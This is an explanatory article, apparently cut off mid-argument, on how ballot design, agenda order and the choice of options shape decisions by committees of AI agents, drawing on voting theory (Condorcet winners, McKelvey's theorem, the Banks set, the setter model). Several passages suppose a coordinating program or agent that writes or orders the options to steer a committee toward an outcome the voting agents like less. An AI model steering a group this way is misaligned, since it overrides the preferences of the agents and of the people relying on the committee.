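# How ballot design shapes the decisions of AI agent committees

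## What is a committee of AI agents, and what does its designer decide?

An agent committee is a group of AI agents whose separate votes or rankings a program combines into one decision. Each agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over several steps and often has tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers give several agents the same problem because separate attempts go wrong in different places, and comparing them may catch some of the errors. The software can take only one action in the end, such as shipping an update or holding it back, so the designer has to decide how to combine the agents' votes or rankings, usually before the agents have seen the question.

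Legislatures have had this problem for much longer, and voting theorists have learned a good deal about it. When a committee takes a series of majority votes, the outcome depends heavily on which options come to a vote and in what order. *Propose or Vote* (2025), a paper on committee procedure, describes this weakness as well documented. The choice and order of options is called the agenda, and whoever decides it is the agenda setter. In an agent committee, the agenda setter may be a human designer, a coordinating program or one of the agents.

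### How several answers become a vote

In *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for running several language models together, the program pastes the agents' final answers into a new prompt and sends it to each agent. The prompt gives the agent a role, states the task, and lists "Solution 1", "Solution 2" and "Solution 3", which are the answers of agents 1, 2 and 3. For an approval vote, the agent must reply with only the numbers of the solutions it accepts. For a cumulative vote, it must divide ten points among the solutions. The ballot is the list of options, including its order and wording. The agent's reply is its vote or, if it puts the options in order, its ranking.

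Some systems repeat the cycle. In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave their agents ten rounds, and in each round every agent sent a message, made a proposal and voted on the proposals. In one setting, three agents had to divide three kinds of goods, and each agent strongly preferred a different kind. In the other, three agents each held part of the data needed to predict how a user would rate a film. A film rating has a correct answer, so an observer can mark the group right or wrong. When agents want different things, there is no correct answer to check against, so a committee has to be judged much more on the fairness of its procedure.

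### Nine agents and three options

Suppose that nine agents must choose what to do with a finished piece of software: "deploy", "test first" or "hand to a person". Each agent ranks the three options and votes sincerely, meaning that its ranking reports its real preferences. Companies already use AI for decisions of this kind. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai et al., 2025) reviews 106 systems, including GoNoGo, which helps a company judge whether a software release is ready.

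| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | deploy | test first | hand to a person |
| 3 | hand to a person | test first | deploy |
| 2 | test first | hand to a person | deploy |

The complete set of rankings is called the profile. A voting rule is the procedure that turns votes into a winner. The most familiar is plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins. Here "deploy" wins with four first places, ahead of "hand to a person" with three and "test first" with two.

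"Test first" wins when the agents vote on two options at a time. It beats "deploy" 5–4, with votes from the group of three and the group of two, and beats "hand to a person" 6–3, with votes from the group of four and the group of two. This makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The term is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. Although four agents rank "deploy" first, it also loses to "hand to a person", 5–4, and the other five agents rank it last.

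Plurality ignores all of this because it counts only the first choice in each ranking. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) point out in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* that plurality fails the Condorcet criterion, which requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Another rule can pick a different winner from the same nine rankings.

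A Condorcet winner need not exist. If the first choices in the table stay the same, but the four "deploy" agents rank "hand to a person" second and the two "test first" agents rank "deploy" second, then "deploy" beats "hand to a person" 6–3, "hand to a person" beats "test first" 7–2, and "test first" still beats "deploy" 5–4. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another, so the majority has no single favourite. The plurality count is still 4–3–2, so this committee would look the same in a log of first choices as the earlier one, which had a clear majority favourite.

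The example shows that a committee of nine agents can choose to deploy even though most of them would rather have tested first. Being the Condorcet winner doesn't make "test first" the right decision, because a Condorcet winner is determined only by the agents' rankings, not by the condition of the software. If the four agents that favour deployment have read the test results and the other five haven't, the four may well be correct.

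### What the designer settles

Several separate choices lie behind that result, and it is easy to run them together.

The designer wrote the three options, and the committee can't choose one that the ballot leaves out, such as releasing the update to one user in a hundred. Removing an option can also change which of the remaining ones wins. The designer also put the options in order. This can mean the sequence of votes, as when two options meet first and the winner then faces the third, or just which option the prompt lists first. Being listed first should make no difference, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does.

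The designer also chooses the fallback, the outcome that takes effect if the agents vote the proposal down. Suppose the nine agents need an outright majority of five votes to act. No option has five first places, so on a single ballot the fallback takes effect, and the person who wrote it has made the decision. In *RoundTable*, the group's previous decision goes back on the ballot beside the new proposals, so the group can always keep it. How often a group does so depends on how hard it is to pass a new proposal. In the task of dividing goods, Cho and colleagues found that the group's total payoff stayed the same in 93 percent of rounds when decisions had to be unanimous, and in 61 percent when the agents ranked the proposals instead. Their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may bargain better, but a demanding threshold will tend to favour the fallback whichever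 agents are voting.

The designer decides who votes, and the voters in an AI committee can be less distinct from one another than people are. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, the five "agents" are five responses generated with the same sampling settings. A designer can add voters simply by calling a model a few more times. But voters that share a model may also share its mistakes, which would make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than it looks.

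A designer can also give some votes more weight than others. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which language models argue before deciding, and finds that some designers weight an agent's vote by its confidence or by how consistently it answered from round to round. The weights and the voting rule can change the result even when the options stay the same. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports on 81,390 stored sets of eight candidate answers. A majority vote picked the right answer 63.8 percent of the time, and a count that gave extra weight to the answers a judge model ranked highly did so about 71 percent of the time. No count could pick a correct answer from a set that had none, so when a committee errs, it helps to examine the supply of options separately from the counting.

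The designer also decides whether language models may choose the rule for combining preferences or only carry out one that the designer has specified. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) treats choosing a rule and carrying it out as separate matters. In each of its test cases, two established rules support different recommendations, so whoever chooses the rule also determines the recommendation, even if the rule is then applied correctly.

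### Where the options come from

The options are often a fixed menu. The agents in *When Agents Disagree* choose among 49 official labels, and each returns the five it considers most probable. In *CollabSim* (2026), a method for studying how well agents collaborate, the agents receive a list of candidates for a role, discuss them in a group chat and then vote; their instructions forbid them to reveal their voting intentions during the discussion. Zhao and colleagues ran their voting experiments on multiple-choice exams because these come with ready-made options. A menu written in advance makes a committee easier to check, because nobody can tailor the options to the case at hand. However, a patient whose disease is not among the 49 labels will still get one of them.

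Elsewhere, a single proposer or a coordinating program writes the list of options. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) describes this arrangement in DAOs, online bodies whose members govern a blockchain project by voting with tokens. Whoever writes a proposal chooses the options, their wording and their order, can publicly favour one of them, and can then vote as well. A coordinating program that drafts the options for an agent committee is in much the same position, especially if it also votes. DAOs and agent committees have begun to overlap. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, discusses agents that take part in governance. It also lists a proposed standard, ERC-8033, for a council of agents that would supply a blockchain with answers. Its members would commit to their answers before revealing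 them, and would have money at stake.

Third, the agents can write the options themselves, as in *MALLM* and *RoundTable*. This spreads the agenda setter's power among the agents, but some of it stays with the program. For example, the template in *MALLM* lists agent 1's answer first. MarsCode Agent, a bug-fixing system in the review by Cai et al., merges candidate repairs before selecting the one with the most votes, and any merging step has to determine which repairs count as the same option. In the nine-agent committee, if a program merged "test first" and "hand to a person" into "do not deploy yet", the ballot would have two options and the committee would vote 5–4 against deployment, even though no agent had changed its mind.

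### How often agents actually vote

Groups of AI agents vote less often than the talk of committees might suggest. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which language models work together, and sorted them by how the group reaches a decision. The most common arrangement was what voting theorists call a dictatorship, in which one agent, with a title such as "leader", "judge" or "critic", has the final say, perhaps after hearing from the others. The other common method was plurality, in which they included absolute majority and unanimity. One system maximised a payoff that its designers had fixed from outside, and some systems made no group decision at all. Zhao and colleagues knew of no voting system for language-model agents that used any other ranking-based rule, so the voting systems they knew of all ignored the agents' second choices.

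Motger and colleagues made a newer and larger count, which shows somewhat more variety. They found 141 studies, the latest from July 2025, describing 151 debate systems. The group decides collectively in 52.3 percent of these systems and a judge agent decides in 39.1 percent; the rest combine the two or do something else. Only 97 of the 151 have a formalised procedure for turning the debate into an answer. Of those 97, 46.4 percent take a majority vote, 20.6 percent have the agents talk until they all agree, 10.3 percent use scores or ranks, and 5.2 percent use a weighted vote. They use "majority vote" to mean that the answer chosen by the most agents wins, even if no more than half chose it. This is plurality in the terms used above, and under it the nine agents would deploy the software immediately.

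The two surveys don't show a trend, because Motger and colleagues looked only at systems that debate, while Zhao and colleagues covered a wider range. Results also depend heavily on the field surveyed. Of the 106 software-engineering systems that Cai et al. examined, only three rely on voting, while 49 give the agents distinct roles such as analyst, coder and tester. The release-management system GoNoGo is not one of the three.

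The ballot also matters in systems that don't hold a vote, which are the majority. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Loganathan, 2025) describes one such design, in which several different models each draft an output. One reasoning agent then compares the drafts, applies safety and policy constraints, and produces the decision. The drafts are the options that agent considers, so whoever chose the drafting models helped determine those options.

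### Parliaments of moral theories

Philosophers ran into a version of the agenda problem while working on moral uncertainty, the question of how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that you could imagine a parliament, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide.

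In Newberry and Ord's main example, a woman called Kira is ordering dinner. She gives 40 percent credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, and that view favours the pork pie. The other 60 percent is split among three views that all condemn the pie. Like "deploy" in the nine-agent committee, the pie has the largest single bloc behind it and a majority against it. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few of them would put first but none strongly objects to. To make even a large bloc bargain, they have the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

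Newberry and Ord raise the question of how to set motions, such as the options on Kira's menu, but mostly leave it unanswered. They point out that other approaches to moral uncertainty take the list of options as given, so the parliament may do so too, and they say motions should follow common sense instead of covering every possibility. Delegates may introduce new options while they bargain. Whether the parliament votes on one meal, on dinners in general or on a whole life remains a matter of judgement. That judgement matters because majorities can form a cycle. In the paper's example, with three equally credible theories, option A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. A parliament that considers two options at a time will therefore endorse A, B or C depending on which pair comes before it. This may be tolerable for one person thinking something over, who both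 holds the beliefs and writes the list, but in an agent committee one party can easily write the list while others hold the beliefs.

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposed building such a parliament out of language models, which requires an explicit step to produce the motions. Each delegate consists of a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. Every generator drafts an answer based on its theory. The delegates then pass the drafts around a circle, and each modifier rewrites the others' drafts to suit its own theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. Once every draft has passed through all the other delegates, each evaluator scores each finished answer between 0 and 1. The total for answer *A* is the sum of *w*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ(*A*), where *s*ⱼ is the score from theory *j* and *w*ⱼ is the credence in that theory. The answer with the highest total wins.

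This is a neat solution to the agenda problem, because there are as many options as delegates, nobody chairs the meeting, and the circle makes each delegate the last editor of exactly one answer. But the last editor may have a lot of power. Ouwerx and colleagues recommend letting modifiers make any change, and they concede that a modifier might learn to delete a draft and start again. The designer also still chooses which theories get a delegate and how much weight each one carries. The proposal descends from Newberry and Ord's parliamentary approach, but its counting rule adds up scores. Newberry and Ord associate that with their approach's main rival, which picks the option with the highest expected moral value across theories. Any parliamentary compromise in the automated version therefore has to come from the editing.

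The experiment tested only the scoring, not the drafting and editing, which set the agenda. Ouwerx and colleagues gave the 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples that people had scored separately for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then tested them on 20 more. The models' error was between 35 and 72 percent lower than when they gave one score for all three theories without having seen any examples. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because a single score can't match three different targets.

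## When can the order of the votes decide the winner?

A committee with more than two options can vote on them two at a time, putting the winner of each vote against the next option until one remains. Voting theorists call this the amendment procedure, and both the US Congress and the British Parliament use it. Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, trace concern about the order of such votes back to a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. The order matters when the agents' preferences form a majority cycle, and its effect then depends on whether the agents consider the later votes when they cast the earlier ones.

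### Three agents in a cycle

The smallest example has three agents and three options.

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B with the votes of agents 1 and 3, B beats C with the votes of agents 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of agents 2 and 3.

Suppose the agents vote sincerely and the agenda setter begins with A against B. A wins, then loses to C, so the committee chooses C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B. The last option introduced always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost. A setter who wants C to win can therefore introduce it last.

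The order of the votes can decide the winner even when the margins aren't close. Leventhall's *Order, order!* describes a ten-member committee with a cycle of two 7–3 majorities and one 6–4 majority, where the chair gets the proposal it wants by putting it last. In the cyclic version of the nine-agent committee, whichever of "deploy", "test first" and "hand to a person" enters last also wins.

An observer couldn't detect the cycle from the log of the votes. The log would show that A beat B and that C beat A, but both results would also be possible if C were the Condorcet winner. Only a vote between B and C would reveal the cycle, and the committee never holds one.

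If three agents ranked three options at random, the order of the votes would matter in about one decision in eighteen. Each agent has six possible rankings, so there are 216 possible combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. Real agents don't rank at random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

### Agents that look ahead

Now suppose each agent knows the whole agenda and the other agents' preferences, and considers where each vote will lead. We can find the winner by working backwards from the final vote. Take the order "A against B, then the winner against C". Nobody can gain by misreporting in the final vote, so C would beat A, and B would beat C. A vote for A in the opening vote is therefore effectively a vote for C. Agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they both vote for B, which wins the opening vote and then the final one.

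Only agent 1 has voted differently. It votes for B even though it prefers A to B, which is a strategic vote, and it gets its second choice instead of its last. The result would have been the same if agents 2 and 3 had kept voting sincerely, so one agent with foresight can be enough to change the winner if it is the right one.

Solving the other two orders in the same way gives these results.

| Order of the votes | Winner with sincere votes | Winner when the agents look ahead |
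|---|---|---|
| A against B, winner against C | C | B |
| B against C, winner against A | A | C |
| A against C, winner against B | B | A |

Each option still wins under one of the orders when agents look ahead, so a setter who knows how they vote has as much power as before. But a wrong guess can hurt the setter. For example, agent 3 might set the agenda and put C, its favorite, last because it expects sincere votes. If the others look ahead, the committee chooses B, which agent 3 likes least.

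Looking ahead also requires information that the setter may control. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that when a setter introduces the options one by one, voters have little choice but to vote sincerely, because they don't know what is coming. A program that sends each pair of options to the agents in a fresh prompt has the same effect, even if its designer didn't intend it.

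The evidence on whether people vote with foresight is mixed. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) cites one study that found that members of the US Congress do, and another that found that successful insincere voting is very rare in the Norwegian parliament.

### McKelvey's theorem

When three options form a cycle, the agenda setter can make any of them win. If the setter can also invent new options, the range of possible outcomes may be far wider.

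Suppose three agents are planning a software release and must decide what percentage of users get the update first and how many days the team watches for faults before everyone else gets it. Each agent prefers whichever plan is closer to its ideal plan, counting one percentage point the same as one day. Agent 1 wants 10 percent and 10 days, agent 2 wants 20 percent and 10 days, and agent 3 wants 15 percent and 19 days. The current plan, 15 percent and 13 days, is the average of the three ideal plans. The setter now proposes three plans, one after another.

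| Plan | Distance from agent 1's ideal | Distance from agent 2's ideal | Distance from agent 3's ideal | Who prefers it to the plan before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent, 13 days | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | (current plan) |
| 15 percent, 8 days | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | agents 1 and 2 |
| 6 percent, 13 days | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | agents 1 and 3 |
| 24 percent, 23 days | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 | agents 2 and 3 |

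Every new plan wins by two votes to one, yet all three agents like the last plan less than the one they started with.

McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that an agenda setter can almost always decide the winner by choosing the order of the votes. In the theorem, the options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, and at least three voters each prefer points closer to their own ideal. They vote sincerely by majority rule, and every point loses to some other point, so there is no Condorcet winner. Under these conditions, any two points *x* and *y* are connected by a finite sequence of proposals from *x* to *y* in which a majority prefers each proposal to the one before it. A setter who knows the voters' preferences can therefore get from any starting point to any chosen outcome by putting the right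 proposals to a vote in order.

This works for a geometric reason. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. In the example, the line through any two agents' ideals is a median line. Any point strictly between the current proposal and its mirror image across a median line, on the straight path joining them, is closer than the current proposal is to every ideal on the line or beyond it. With an odd number of voters, the voters with those ideals are a majority, so the setter can move the proposal almost as far as the mirror image and win the vote.

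If all the median lines crossed at one point, no proposal could beat that point, and mirror images would never take a proposal further away from it. When they don't, the current proposal always has a mirror image across some median line that lies further from the centre. The setter can repeat this step with other lines until the current proposal is so far from what the voters want that a majority will accept the setter's real target instead.

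If the three agents disagreed on only one dimension, the percentage, and wanted 10, 15 and 20, then 15 would beat every other number, because any majority for a change would have to include the agent who wants 15. With two or more dimensions, an unbeaten point exists only if the voters' ideals are balanced in a special way. Leventhall explains that one such arrangement pairs the other voters on exactly opposite sides of a central one, and that a small change in anyone's ideal can destroy it.

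The result also holds when preferences are not measured by distance. In a second paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey assumed only that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters have exactly the same preferences in any region. A setter can then generally reach virtually any point, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

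### What limits the setter

The theorem guarantees that a path exists but doesn't give its length. Feld and colleagues worked out how far a setter can get in a given number of votes. Their result uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its radius, *r*, measures how far the voters are from having an unbeaten point. If the current proposal lies at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, *k* votes can take the outcome no further than *d* + 2*kr* from the centre. In the release example, *r* is about 2.9 and the current plan is almost exactly at the centre, so three votes could move it by at most about 18, and they moved it by 13.5.

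Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, so a setter would need an impractically long agenda to reach an extreme result. Agent committees often have only three or five members, so this offers them less reassurance. But the yolk can't be wider than the spread of the voters' ideals. If all the agents run on one model and want nearly the same thing, each vote can move the outcome only slightly.

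Ordinary rules of procedure restrict the setter further, for example by limiting how much a new proposal may differ from the current one. Feld and colleagues give an example in which *r* is 1 and no proposal may move more than 6 units. One vote can then move an outcome 10 units from the centre outward by at most 0.58, compared with up to 2 without the limit. An outcome 30 units from the centre can move outward by at most 0.2.

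A stronger rule puts the status quo, the plan already in force, last on the agenda. A new plan must then beat the status quo directly to win, so the setter can do no better than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the release example, the plan of 24 percent and 23 days would have faced the original plan in the final vote and lost 3–0.

Announcing the agenda in advance also limits the setter, provided the agents look ahead. The outcome then can't be further than *d* + 4*r* from the centre, however many votes the setter schedules. In the example, that limit is about 12, so the setter couldn't have reached the final plan, which was 13.5 from the centre.

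Two of McKelvey's assumptions may hold better for committees of AI agents than for parliaments. The first is that the agenda setter knows every voter's preferences. This is hard with politicians, but a coordinating program could learn the agents' preferences by asking copies of them to choose between pairs of proposals beforehand. The second is that the setter has a supply of tailored proposals, which a language model can write easily. But the theorem also requires voters to act on very small differences between proposals, and an agent whose answers vary from one run to the next may not do so reliably.

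### Condorcet winners and the Banks set

Many committees choose from a short fixed list, where the most important limit on the setter's power is the existence of a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner wins every vote it takes part in, so under the amendment procedure it wins no matter when it enters. In the original nine-agent profile, "test first" therefore wins in all three orders. Barberà and Gerber prove that this also holds when the voters look ahead. They also prove that if there is no Condorcet winner, at least two options can win, depending on the order. So for a committee with an odd number of agents and strict rankings, the setter has some power over the result exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

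Voters' foresight did not change which options the setter could make win in the three-option cycle, but it can when there are four or more options. Barberà and Gerber give this preference profile as an example.

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | W | Z |
| 2 | W | Z | Y | X |
| 3 | Z | Y | X | W |

All three agents prefer Y to X, but if they vote sincerely, the setter can still get X elected. The setter puts Y against Z first, then the winner against W, then the winner of that vote against X. Z beats Y, W beats Z, and X beats W, each by two votes to one.

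If the agents look ahead, the same order elects Z. Agent 2 likes W best, but it can see that W would lose the final vote to X, which it likes least. In the second vote, between Z and W, it therefore votes for Z instead, and Z then beats X in the final vote. No other order elects X either when the agents look ahead.

*Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) identifies exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure when everyone looks ahead. Theorists now call these options the Banks set. *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, by Miller, Grofman and Feld, describes how to find them by building a chain. The chain can start with any option. Each option added must beat all those already in the chain, and the chain is complete when no remaining option does. The last option in the chain is in the Banks set. Repeating this from every starting option, with every possible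 choice along the way, gives the whole set.

X can never finish on top of such a chain. It beats only W, so the chain would have to be W followed by X, and Y beats both. Y, Z and W can each finish on top. In the three-option cycle, every option can, so foresight didn't narrow the setter's choice there.

In some agent committees, the agents propose the options themselves, so there is no single agenda setter. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, studied committees whose members form the agenda and found that, under the amendment procedure, the possible outcomes are again the Banks set. The result therefore still depends on the agenda when members share the power to propose, but the committee avoids outcomes like X, which everyone likes less than Y.

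### The successive procedure

*Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) sets out the questions that voters face under two procedures. Under the amendment procedure, the chair asks whether to select the first option over the second, and then whether to select the winner over the third. Many parliaments in continental Europe, including those of Germany, France and Spain, use the successive procedure, in which the chair asks whether to approve each option in turn until one is approved. If the committee rejects every option before the last, the last one wins by default.

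The successive procedure gives whoever sets the order more room to influence the result. Bredereck and colleagues assume that a sincere voter says yes to an option only if it prefers that option to everything still to come. On that assumption, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to win only if it is one of the last two options in the order.

If the program puts "test first" to a vote at the start, only two of the nine agents prefer it to both alternatives, so the committee rejects it 7–2. "Hand to a person" then beats "deploy" 5–4. "Test first" loses because it came up too early, even though a majority prefers it to each alternative. It wins if it comes second or third, and "deploy" loses in every order. "Test first" would also win at the start if the agents looked ahead, since six of the nine would see that rejecting it leads to "hand to a person", which they like less.

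Language-model agents may not vote as Bredereck and colleagues assume. Barberà and Gerber remark that non-strategic voting has no clear definition under the successive procedure. An agent asked "Should we test first?" might say yes because testing seems reasonable, without comparing it with the later options. A committee of such agents would tend to approve the first acceptable option, so the setter would want to put its favourite first.

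The two procedures still differ when agents look ahead. Barberà and Gerber show that any option a setter can get through under the amendment procedure can also win under the successive one, but not vice versa. In their four-option profile, the successive order X, W, Z, Y elects X, although all three agents prefer Y to X. If the vote reached Z, the committee would approve it, since a majority prefers Z to Y. It would therefore approve W to avoid Z, and it approves X to avoid W, so Y never comes up for a vote.

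Raising the threshold above a simple majority doesn't solve the problem either. Barberà and Gerber find that a simple majority leaves the setter powerless in the largest set of profiles of any threshold. In the profiles where the setter has some power, no single threshold is always best.

Bredereck and colleagues also measured how much the order of votes can change the winner with real preferences. They took 135 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and assumed that everyone votes sincerely. For each profile, they counted how many options other than the original winner could win under some order of votes.

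| Share of other options that some order can elect (average) | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with three or four options | 0 percent | 15.7 percent |
| Profiles with five or more options | 3.5 percent | 8.1 percent |

All 108 profiles had a Condorcet winner, which suggests that a setter who controls only the order of pairwise votes usually can't change the outcome. But the data record people's preferences, and nobody has shown that the rankings of language-model agents produce a Condorcet winner as often.

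When a winning order exists, it is easy to find. The number of steps in Bredereck and colleagues' algorithms grows roughly with the square or cube of the number of options, so a coordinating program could run them almost instantly. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that most European parliaments should switch to the amendment procedure.

Yang (2022), in *On the Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, studied how hard it is to compute which voters or options to add or remove to change the result. By this measure, the amendment procedure resists tampering with the voters better than the successive procedure does, but it resists tampering with the options less well. These results describe how the difficulty grows in large elections. The difficulty gives little protection to a committee of nine agents, where a program can try every possibility.

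### The flying club

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott tested agenda influence on a large flying club they belonged to, which had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that members still held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was going to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

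With a few hundred options, pairwise votes would have taken hundreds of rounds. *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (Levine and Plott, 1975) treats an agenda more broadly, as the way a group bundles its options when it adopts or eliminates them. For example, choosing the size of the fleet by vote would eliminate all fleets of other sizes at once. The successive procedure is the extreme case, in which one of the two bundles in each vote holds a single option.

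Levine and Plott modeled mathematically how such bundles influence a group, applied the model to a real decision, and ran several series of experiments. They concluded that the agenda is a major factor in what a group chooses, and that its influence is regular enough to model. The 1978 article is more cautious, saying that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", but that the limits of this range and the exact principles behind the influence are unknown.

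The club's meeting is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments, because experimenters can test more than one group. We can't tell from a single meeting what the members would have chosen under a different agenda, and the people who helped shape the agenda had a stake in the result.

In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) point out that the results showing foresight limits the agenda's influence assume the amendment procedure, while Congress and real committees often use other kinds of agenda, including bundled ones. When they allowed every type in common parliamentary use, they found that the agenda had more influence, even with voters who look ahead.

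### Sequential votes among language models

No published experiment appears to have put language-model agents through the same pairwise votes in different orders. The nearest studies test something else. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), a language model acts as agenda setter, but it makes one final offer and the others vote on that. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares simple, ranked, cumulative and approval voting, all of which present every answer to the agents at once. *EMS* (2026) uses the term "sequential voting" for the order in which a program collects the agents' votes. The program stops once the majority is settled, which saves computing time but doesn't change the options.

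If each agent submits one ranking and a program runs the pairwise votes from those rankings, the program never changes a vote because of what comes next. The results for sincere voting therefore hold exactly, without any need for an experiment, and in a cycle the option that enters the voting last wins. Such a program doesn't need an agenda, though. With three options, it can just as easily compare all three pairs and report any cycle.

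If the agents vote afresh in each round, the effect of the order is much less certain. An agent might vote with later rounds in mind, fail to follow its own ranking, or favour whichever option the prompt lists first. An experiment would have to keep the agents' rankings fixed, try every order of votes, and tell only some of the agents about the later votes.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found cycles in the choices that language models make between pairs of options, across models and subject areas. No single ranking could explain these cycles. The paper proposes that a model behaves like a mixture of several consistent rankings, and such a mixture often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. If so, a committee made up of copies of one model could contain a majority cycle. Even a single model that picks a winner by comparing options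 two at a time might pick a different one when the pairs come in a different order.

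## How much power has an agent that chooses the only proposal?

When a committee votes on its options in pairs, every option eventually reaches the ballot. An agenda setter that makes the only proposal can keep all the other options off the ballot. The other agents must then choose between the proposal and the fallback, so the setter's power depends largely on how bad the fallback is.

### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

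Suppose three agents must decide what percentage of users will get a software update on its first day. Their ideals are 25, 40 and 70 percent, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to its ideal. A coordinating agent wants 100 percent. It has no vote, but it makes the only proposal, which needs two votes to pass. If the proposal fails, the fallback is 0 percent.

The coordinating agent can't get 100, because the agents that want 25 and 40 both prefer 0, which is closer to what they want. But it can get 80, because the agent that wants 70 votes for it and the agent that wants 40 is indifferent between 80 and 0, which are equally far from 40. We can assume that indifferent agents vote yes. If the voters could make a counterproposal, 40 would beat 80 and every other figure.

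*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced this model to explain public spending. Its typical setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. With preferences like those above, the median voter, the one in the middle, determines what can pass. If the median voter's ideal is *m* and the fallback *q* is below it, the setter can pass anything up to 2*m* − *q*.

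| Fallback | Best proposal the setter can pass | Fallback's distance from the median agent's ideal | Outcome's distance from the median agent's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | none | 20 | 20 |

The last two columns are identical, so the median agent ends up exactly as far from its ideal as it would have under the fallback. The setter gains most when the fallback is worst. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one.

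Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may do part of what it wants without asking them. If 20 percent of users got the update automatically, the setter could extend it to only 60 percent instead of 80, and 60 is closer to what the median agent wants. By the same reasoning, Romer and Rosenthal warned that a plan in Congress to review federal programmes from a budget of zero might strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. A fallback of "do nothing" gives the proposer more power if doing nothing would leave the voters badly off, though the designer of an agent committee may choose it because it seems safe.

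A higher voting threshold reduces the setter's power. If all three agents had to agree, the setter would need the vote of the agent that wants 25, and that agent accepts nothing above 50.

This model assumes that the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept, and that they vote only once, on one number. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. A setter that doesn't know what will pass has less power. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer that is unsure what the other side will veto and can offer a menu instead of a single proposal. When a veto is likely enough, the proposer does best to offer the full menu, and the vetoing side often gets its first choice.

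### A setter that can revise its proposal

If the committee votes several times, the setter can adapt each proposal to the result of the previous vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can make the setter close to a dictator, even when all the voters look ahead. The paper's example has four options and preferences like these.

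| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter (no vote) | W | X | Y | Z |
| Agent 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Agent 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Agent 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The fallback starts as Z, and there are three rounds. In each round the setter proposes an option, which becomes the new fallback if a majority accepts it. The committee ends up with W, even though all three voters prefer Z to W.

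In the last round, if Z is still the fallback, the setter will propose Y, the only option that beats it. If Y is the fallback, the setter will propose X, and if X is the fallback, the setter will propose W. Each of these proposals passes.

One round earlier, if Y is the fallback and the setter proposes X, accepting leads to W and rejecting leads to X. Agents 1 and 3 prefer W, so they accept. If Z is the fallback instead and the setter proposes Y, accepting leads to X and rejecting leads to Y. Agents 1 and 2 prefer X, so they accept.

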